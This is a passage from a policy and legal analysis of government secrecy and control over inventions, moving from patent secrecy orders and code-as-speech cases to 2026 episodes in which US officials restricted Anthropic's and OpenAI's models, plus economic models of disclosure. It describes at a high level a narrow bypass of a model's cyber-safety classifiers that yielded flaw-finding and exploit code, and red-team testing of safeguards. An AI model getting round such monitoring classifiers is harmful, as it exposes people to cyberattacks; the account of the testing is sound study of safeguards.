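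The article was already secret under the Act when the editors asked for a technical check, but their request contributed to the injunction, since a court can stop publication only if the government learns of it in time. If the magazine had printed the article without asking, the Energy Department would have had to choose between prosecuting journalists and doing nothing. But Rathjens had also sent officials a copy, so they would probably have acted even if the editors had kept quiet.

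The born-secret rule does not depend on disclosure by the owner, so Restricted Data can also cover private research that nobody intends to publish. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of SILEX, a privately developed Australian method of enriching uranium with lasers, to be Restricted Data.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a common method of taking a file's digital fingerprint into a cipher. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and his request, like Karn's, prompted a refusal. Officials said that he did need a licence, and at first they said the same about his academic paper explaining the method.

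Bernstein sued in 1995. His trial judge decided that source code was speech, which the judge in Karn's case had only assumed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and did not allow a court to review a refusal.

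That September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning as persuasive, but no court has to follow it. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the trial court. A judge dismissed it in 2003 after officials indicated that they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

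Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly a device for doing things. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The decision still stands, but it did not strike down the export rules. The judges sent the case back for reconsideration under the new regulations and said that courts must also weigh what code can do when it runs.

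Later courts have mostly upheld restrictions on software for that second reason. Mark and Scher list decisions on programs that break copy protection on films, exports of nuclear reactor simulation software, and files for making untraceable guns. Establishing that code is speech has therefore seldom been enough to defeat a regulation aimed at what the code does.

### Why secrecy orders escape review

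No court has decided whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment. Nestor searched a legal database in March 2025 and found only two cases that raised the question, though others could be under seal. One was the Damnjanovics'. In the other, the plaintiff never identified any order against him.

She blames the standing rules, which require a plaintiff to have a present or imminent injury that a court can remedy. The Air Force had lifted the orders on the Damnjanovics' invention, so the judge treated the restriction on their speech as a past injury. They had obeyed the law and stayed silent while the orders lasted, and they lost their right to challenge the ban once the orders were lifted.

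An inventor who sues before receiving a secrecy order cannot prove that one is coming. Nestor describes a man named Farag, who claimed to have found a cheap way to separate the uranium used in bombs. He asked the government to keep his application secret, and when the Defense and Energy departments declined, he sued in 2007 to make them do it. He later asked for $500 million as well. The court found the danger he described "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. The judge was deciding whether Farag had a personal stake in the case. An agency needs no such stake to judge that an invention is dangerous, so Nestor reads too much into the court's remark in thinking that it casts doubt on all secrecy orders.

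Inventors whose orders are still in force have standing, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and a careless filing could expose them to prison or the loss of their patent. *Halpern* helps them somewhat by showing that a judge can hear a sealed case about an invention the plaintiff already knows. But the Second Circuit found a waiver of the privilege in the statute's section on compensation, and it is uncertain whether that waiver extends to a constitutional claim.

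An agency could end even a well-prepared plaintiff's case by lifting the secrecy order before judgment. It is most likely to do so for inventors with publicity and good lawyers, who would also make the best test cases. Davida and the Seattle inventors had their orders lifted within months, long before a court could have ruled. Nestor proposes that Congress preserve an inventor's right to sue after an order ends and improve the procedures for hearing secret cases. The first change would probably do more, because agencies could no longer end a challenge by lifting one inventor's order.

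### Applying the rulings to AI

Mark and Scher consider two ways Congress might restrain AI. A licensing scheme would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a powerful model. A classification scheme would let the government declare some AI research secret even if the government had not funded it. Their doubts about classification are more persuasive because they think both policies are sound and because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

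Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive if it has the safeguards that courts demand of other permit systems for speech. Officials would need clear standards and short deadlines, the government would have to justify each refusal, and a refused developer would need access to a court. The Ninth Circuit panel found much the same safeguards missing in Bernstein's case. Courts might not even require them if they saw the tests as rules about a product's behaviour rather than about speech, but Mark and Scher admit that this distinction is hard to draw for a system that produces text. If a court decided that a test restricted content, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher are encouraged by the Supreme Court's 2010 decision to let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without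 proof that an attack was imminent.

The strength of a developer's case would depend on what the government tried to restrict. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its responses, because they instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea. They compare weights with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher write that it denied protection. Their conclusion is still plausible, but a developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which is close to the Sixth Circuit's reason for protecting source code. Even if a court accepted that argument, it could uphold a restriction aimed at what the weights can do, as courts have with other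 software.

Bernstein and Junger help a company less if it offers its model only as a hosted service, without releasing a copy, because both men wanted to publish their code. The company's users may have a stronger claim. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive speech as well as to express it. A customer sued over the loss of Anthropic's models in 2026. In such a case, the government could answer that its letter restricted only foreigners and that the company chose to cut off everyone else.

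The slow pace of litigation would also be a problem. The controls on Anthropic ended after 18 days, and Warren took 17 days to go from a temporary order to an injunction in an urgent case. A developer that sued at once might have obtained a first ruling just as the restriction ended. After that, it could have faced the same objection as the Damnjanovics, that its injury was in the past.

Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying privately produced AI research would be a classic prior restraint. To enforce it, the government would have to prove something like the immediate and irreparable harm required by Stewart's test. In September 2025, they thought the government lacked the kind of evidence it had for the destructive power of nuclear weapons. *The Progressive* is the closest precedent for such a ban, but Warren relied on a nuclear weapons statute,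 and no similar statute covers AI. A paper with working instructions for a weapon would be easier to stop than one describing a better way to train models.

A developer would lose much of this protection by applying for a patent on the same training method, because a secrecy order on the application would also cover a paper that was still unpublished.

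## What happened in 2026 when AI developers showed the US government their models

In 2026 AI developers showed the US government their newest models mainly by letting officials test them. A developer that files no patent application cannot receive a secrecy order, but in June the government restricted two companies that had shared models this way. Anthropic switched off two models three days after launching them, after receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. OpenAI held back a family of models at the government's request and launched them later.

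### Ways to report a model

The older channel is a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. According to the news digest Senx AI (2026), CAISI announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate new models before release. By then it had run 40 such evaluations, including some with OpenAI and Anthropic.

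President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was a covered frontier model and, if it was, give the government access to it. The government and the developer would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests. The order mentions only tests of cyber capabilities, so as written it would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking.

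Under the order, officials may have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. Many news reports instead describe this as 30 days before public release. A developer that used the full period and then ran a partner stage would wait more than 30 days between showing officials the model and selling it to the public.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but it can still use export law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

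Officials finished the framework by early August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the tests and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House nevertheless decided to show it only to participating companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those at a meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that other firms would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

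The order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use its access. Outsiders cannot tell whether those rules stop the Commerce Department from imposing export controls based on what testers find. Such a limit may be the most important term in the framework for a developer deciding whether to report.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Early warning would arguably be most useful for open models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, whereas developers can still switch off a closed model after release.

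Other laws make some reporting compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and to report serious incidents involving the riskiest ones. Both laws protect confidential material in these reports. At the federal level, the NSA and two other agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to. Reporting is the last of the practices' five stages, according to the National Law Review's *When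 the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

### Powers the government could use after a report

An official who learns something alarming from a confidential capability report can consider several legal powers, most of which Congress created for other purposes.

| Power | What it depends on | What it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A patent application | A training method or design in the application, and papers about it | Does not apply if nobody files |
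| Classification | Government ownership, production or control of the information | The government's own test results, and work done under contract | Does not cover a developer's independent research |
| Export control | An export, or a release to a foreigner, of a controlled item | Weights and source code and, on the Commerce Department's 2026 reading, remote use of a model | Does not cover most published material |
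| Restricted Data | Nuclear content | Nuclear weapons information in a model's answers or in test reports | Does not cover hacking, biology or AI in general |
| Defense Production Act | The needs of national defence | Priority for government orders, and information about the industry | Compels supply or answers, but is not a ban on publication |
| Economic sanctions | A declared national emergency | Services to foreigners, including some cloud services | Exempts "informational materials" |

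Classification can affect a developer indirectly. Under the June order, the government may share its classified assessments with the developer whose model it tested. Employees who accept one must keep it secret. The company could still publish tests it ran earlier, but it might find it harder to show that its later tests did not draw on the government's results.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report safety tests of their largest models. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. The Act is better suited to obtaining information or computing capacity than to keeping a model off the market, and most of it lapses unless Congress renews it.

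Sanctions law covers cloud services more clearly than export law does, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But the exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of export law's is-informed letter, which can take effect at once. That speed may explain why the government chose export law in June even though it fit the situation awkwardly.

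### Anthropic's models from launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

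The government had examined these safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack them for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

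By 12 June, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it shut off both models for everyone.

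Anthropic objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. The company argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

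If the comparison with other models is accurate, it is a good argument, because withdrawing Fable would have denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial reason to minimise the problem. It had also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official could reasonably have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what the next bypass might reveal, especially with such a capable model.

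On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Miller reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. This wording implies that he thought the risks had fallen.

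Lutnick's letter distinguished foreigners from Americans, but the classifier applies to all users equally, so the remedy did not match the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed about foreign access. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that officials were mainly concerned about the bypass and wrote the order in terms of nationality because export law required it.

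Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government research. According to DW, Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so these promises reveal little about how willingly it would have reported otherwise. They do show that control can lead a developer to report more, at least when the government can switch off its product.

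### The two legal grounds

The Commerce Department had often used is-informed letters before, mostly to require licences for selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

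Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

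Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these provisions covered a hosted AI model. The statute defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and the letter did not identify any such item. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had extended controls to model weights but not to models as such. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word cannot have referred to hosted AI models.

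They doubted more strongly that using a model remotely is an export at all. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the program. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department published opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote use, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it.

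The *Harvard Law Review* essay also argues from the department's treatment of ordinary software. Releasing source code to a foreigner inside the United States can be a deemed export, but releasing object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can distill a model by querying it millions of times and training their own on the answers. Anthropic has complained of this. But distillation, like reconstructing source code, is slow and imperfect, and the rules do not treat the possibility of reconstruction as a release.

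The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exception for published software. This seems less promising, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

A control on Anthropic's own foreign engineers would be easier to defend, because some of them may handle the weights directly. Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June, which left him defending the weaker part of his order. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign spies would use them, but found no precedent for requiring licences for every foreigner on that basis, regardless of country or purpose.

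Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, while one of its customers challenged it in court. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, so it lost access when the restrictions took effect, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company asked the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

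Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable's answers might be protected informational materials. To counter the defence that Anthropic had chosen to cut off its American customers, Legion wrote in its complaint that the company "took no independent action" and had obeyed the government. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so there was nothing left for an injunction to stop. It is unclear what happened to the case after that. The department has kept its broad reading of export law.

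### GPT-5.6 from preview to public release

OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 when Anthropic switched off its models. Officials had seen what the new model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, then asked OpenAI to offer it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

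A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that Altman told his staff the same day that the release would be limited.

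OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was limiting access at the government's request. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners were to get access at first, and Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's milder description of the process, in which OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback.

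OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, because doing so would keep the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer systems. It cooperated because it thought a short preview was the quickest way to a general release. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July.

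The government's request may not account for the whole 13-day delay, because OpenAI might have held the model back briefly anyway. In the company's own tests, the most powerful version had found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI cited its remaining uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release, and it planned two more weeks of testing by human experts during the preview. But Altman told his staff that the arrangement was not the company's preferred way of releasing models, so the government probably made the preview smaller or longer than OpenAI would have chosen.

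### Whether reporting led to the restrictions

An order came after Anthropic let officials test its safeguards, but that timing is weak evidence that the testing caused the order. The Amazon report would have reached the government even if Anthropic had told officials nothing. By then Fable 5 was on public sale, and Anthropic had been openly describing Mythos's hacking abilities since it gave an earlier version to selected partners in April. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If he is right, Anthropic's public statements did more to bring about the controls than its confidential disclosures did.

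The timing also suggests that the Amazon report prompted officials to act. They had weeks before the launch to object to what they found, and delaying a product is much easier than recalling one, but they acted only after they knew of the bypass.

Statements by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, partly support the opposite view. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him in July about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. CAISI tests models with their developers' cooperation, so results from those tests could have contributed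 to the order.

Kessler may be partly right, even though he had a motive for denying that one company's complaint could shut down another's product. The Amazon report could have prompted officials to act, while what they already knew from testing convinced them that the bypass mattered. In that case, confidential access would have made the order more likely without triggering it. The public evidence does not rule this out.

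The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of them, and the Pentagon later labelled it a supply chain risk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that in August a judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful. The ruling concerned a different department and different powers, so it does not prove that Lutnick acted from the same motive. OpenAI's treatment suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation, because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment and the government still restricted its next model. But hostility could help explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request.

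The OpenAI case fits the claim about disclosure better. GPT-5.6 was not yet public, and no outside report of a flaw is known to have prompted the government's request. Officials asked for limits on the model's release because of what they had learned from OpenAI about its capabilities. If OpenAI had launched the model without showing it to them, they could not have made the request when they did.

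The government might well have acted later anyway. Two weeks earlier it had restricted a comparable model that was already on sale, and it could have sent OpenAI a similar letter within days of a surprise launch. In that case, reporting the model led to a slower launch instead of a shutdown after launch, which was probably better for OpenAI because it did not have to take a product away from customers. Neither case includes a developer that had an equally capable model and told the government nothing, which would have been a useful comparison.

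CAISI had done 40 earlier evaluations, and most of its testing did not lead to any public restriction. But those evaluations are a poor basis for calculating the risk of restriction, because few of the models can have been as good at hacking as Mythos, and officials may have made requests after some of the tests that neither side disclosed. The June cases became known because Anthropic's customers lost a service and OpenAI announced its preview.

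Testing may also have shortened both restrictions. CAISI examined Anthropic's improved safeguards before Lutnick withdrew his order, and it tested GPT-5.6 again before the general release. Without the ability to test the models, the government would have had to rely on the developers' assurances or keep the limits in place. The two companies waited 18 and 13 days, while Geer waited at least eight years for the Air Force to give up its order.

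### The dispute over licensing

Critics say these episodes created a licensing system without a licensing law. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, describes an "informal" regime with no consistent rules. Conner calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system" in his title. The critics worry about favouritism, because a company that officials treat badly has no published standard to cite and nobody to appeal to.

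The White House rejects this description. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had received a green light, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. He pointed to the disclaimer in the June order and said that all testing was voluntary.

The official's reply is legally correct about OpenAI, because no statute or order required the company to wait, but it does not fully describe the choice OpenAI faced. In testimony to Congress in July, Kessler, who can impose export controls, was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that any company tempted to ignore the executive order's voluntary route now knows that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. That link between the voluntary route and export controls makes a request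 harder to refuse. Anthropic, by contrast, was under a formal licence requirement from 12 June until Lutnick withdrew it.

An ordinary licensing system would also give companies some protection. They would know which models need approval and how long a decision may take, and they could challenge a refusal. Instead, the companies had some of the burdens of licensing and few of its safeguards. Kessler acknowledged that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application receives, and said that the law did not require it.

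The office that tests the models has since become less independent and less open. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research. Developers that share models with CAISI now have less public evidence of how it reaches its conclusions and more reason to wonder whether politics affects those conclusions.

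The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a light approach based on self-policing. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make review compulsory, the American AI Security Act, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment, along with information about the models' training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more.

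Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The 30-day rule gives encryption exporters similar protection today. The bill would give developers a more predictable process than Anthropic or OpenAI had in June. It would also give the NSA much more power over American products than it had over DES, when it could only try to persuade IBM to change the design.

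## Why telling the state can bring control, and how far the precedents carry over to AI

The November 2026 bill would compel developers to show the NSA their models. Under the present voluntary system, whether they do so depends on how they expect officials to use the information. Economists have studied similar choices in markets and planned economies, where one side has information and the other has power over the terms.

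Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer can't judge an idea until he has heard it, and by then he no longer needs to pay for it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine clock solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After Harrison showed officials his clock, they kept changing the conditions for the prize. According to the paper, he waited forty years and needed George III's help to get his reward.

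Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 to the inventor working alone. If she explains it fully, the investor could take it, keep the whole 100 and leave her with nothing. So she keeps quiet and makes 40, and the other 60 is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because one side can exploit a step the other cannot take back.

The paradox fits inventors such as Farrand, whose idea the government wanted to use. It fits most secrecy orders less well, because an agency that suppresses an invention may not want to use it. But AI developers face a hold-up problem, because they spend heavily on training a model before officials can test it, and every week of delay then costs them sales. A developer with a finished model may accept conditions that it would have rejected before training began.

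### The ratchet effect

The theory closest to the fear of reporting comes from research on Soviet-style planning. A factory's managers know how much it can produce, but the central planner doesn't. If they produce a lot this year, the planner will demand more next year, so they hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses this as a game in which the planner cannot promise to ignore what he learns.

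This example uses their cost formula with invented numbers. An efficient factory that produces 20 units makes a profit of 50 this year, but the planner then knows it is efficient and sets terms that leave it no profit next year. If it produces only 10 units, as a less efficient factory would, it makes 25 this year. The planner then takes it for a less efficient factory and offers terms that let it make 50 next year. Hiding its efficiency earns the factory 75 over two years, compared with 50 for revealing it. A planner who expects this is harder to fool, so in the full model all, some or none of the efficient factories may hide their efficiency, depending partly on how much they value future profit.

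The planner would do at least as well if he could commit in advance, because he could always promise to do what he would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners seldom commit. They can change the terms later, their successors may not feel bound by old promises, and it is hard to write a plan that covers everything they might learn. All of these reasons apply to a government that tests AI models. For example, an official at the testing office cannot bind the Commerce Department or the next president.

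Freixas and colleagues expected the same effect in regulation. If a regulated company cuts its costs, the regulator may lower the company's prices. They also cite research on how car makers respond to changing emissions rules. They found that a planner may initially offer better terms than he otherwise would, to get strong factories to reveal themselves. A government could do something similar by giving early reporters quick decisions.

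Developers may also keep reporting but disclose less. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that no incentive scheme offered in the first period of their model would make every agent reveal its ability exactly, and that agents of different ability would often behave alike. Developers with very different AI models might likewise send officials equally bland reports. Geer did something like this when he left the word "stealth" out of his drone application.

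*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a version of this argument to Anthropic. According to the post, the company had already accepted commercial losses to limit what Fable 5 would do, then invited government scrutiny by loudly publicising Mythos's hacking abilities. The post is sympathetic to Anthropic. Its example concerns public warnings more than confidential reports, but a rival could still learn from it to say less in both.

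The comparison with factories has a limit. A factory hides how much it can produce by producing less, which costs it money. A developer can refuse to report and still sell its best model, but selling the model reveals what it can do. To hide that for long, the developer would have to keep the model off the market or sell a weaker one.

### A developer's decision in numbers

The following illustration uses invented figures. Let B be what a developer gains by reporting, such as expert testing or official goodwill. Let q1 be the chance of control if it reports, q0 the chance if it doesn't, and C the cost of control to the developer. It reports if

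B > (q1 − q0) × C.

Suppose B is 5, q1 is 0.2, q0 is 0.1 and C is 100. Reporting raises the expected cost of control by (0.2 − 0.1) × 100, or 10. That is more than the benefit of 5, so the developer stays silent. If a legal limit on the length of control cuts C to 40, reporting adds an expected cost of only 4, and the developer reports. With the other values unchanged, the developer reports when C is below 50.

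The developer must also believe that officials will keep to the limit. If it sees a one-in-four chance that they will get round it, C is 40 three times out of four and 100 otherwise, for an average of 55. Reporting then adds 5.5 to the developer's expected costs, and it again stays silent. With these figures, a developer will not report if it thinks the chance of officials getting round the limit is more than one in six.

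In the formula, control costs the same whenever it comes, but a delay before launch may cost much less than a shutdown afterwards. If a delay costs 40 and a shutdown costs 120, the expected cost is 8 for reporting (0.2 × 40) and 12 for silence (0.1 × 120), so the developer should report even if B is zero. This could explain why a company in OpenAI's position would cooperate even though it expected the government to ask for limits.

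Different kinds of historical evidence help with different terms:

- The patent office's counts give a rough idea of q1 for inventors who file, and the low rate at which agencies lift orders suggests a high C.
- Statutes help with q0. It is zero for secrecy orders but not for export controls.
- The statistical studies of secrecy orders inform C. Part of the loss they found fell on other inventors, however, and a developer thinking only of itself would leave that out.
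- Court rulings also bear on C, because they show how little of the loss an inventor is likely to recover.
- Case histories are most useful for B, since they record what people such as IBM's engineers gained from cooperation, but they overrepresent control and so are a poor guide to q1.
- The events of 2026 suggest that q0 for a publicly released AI model is well above zero, since an outside report can reach officials.

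### Inventions then and AI models now

The table compares the inventions in the older cases with today's leading AI models. The last column shows how each difference is likely to affect the chance that the government will impose control.

| Feature | Inventions then | AI models now | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A document that nobody can recall after publication | Usually a service that the developer can switch off | Likelier, because control still works after release |
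| Need for a patent or export licence | Inventors needed one or the other to protect or sell their work | Developers need no patent and, before June 2026, had little reason to think remote use needed a licence | Less likely, because no office automatically reviews every model |
| Firms able to reach the same result | Often unknown to officials | A few leaders, with rivals close behind | Likelier while the lead lasts, less likely once rivals catch up |
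| Government as customer | Important to contractors, but not to most private inventors | An important buyer and testing partner | Likelier, mainly through informal requests |
| Ease of reversal | Ending secrecy released the idea for good | Officials can restore access and restrict it again | Likelier, though control may also end sooner |
| Visibility at release | Officials might not notice a paper or product for years | Many users start testing at once | Likelier, whether or not the developer has reported |

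The number of capable firms matters because control achieves little if a competitor abroad soon offers the same thing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. By comparison, IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years. A six-month lead would give officials a reason to act quickly, but the benefit of control would not last.

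Most of these differences make control more likely than it was for a typical inventor, but they do not make reporting riskier to the same degree. When a service is visible and officials can switch it off, control is more likely without a report (q0) as well as with one (q1). If q0 in the illustration rises from 0.1 to 0.16 and nothing else changes, reporting adds only 4 to the expected cost of control, so the developer reports.

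This reasoning fails for two kinds of model. The first is a model whose weights the developer publishes. A government that hears of it only at release has little left to control, so the developer risks more by reporting it beforehand, as a cryptographer with an unpublished paper once did. The second is a powerful model that a developer uses only inside the company, like a manufacturing process that never leaves the factory. Outsiders cannot test it, so q0 may be very low. Congress closed this gap for nuclear inventions by requiring inventors to report them, but it has passed no similar law for AI.

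### Extending secrecy to AI research

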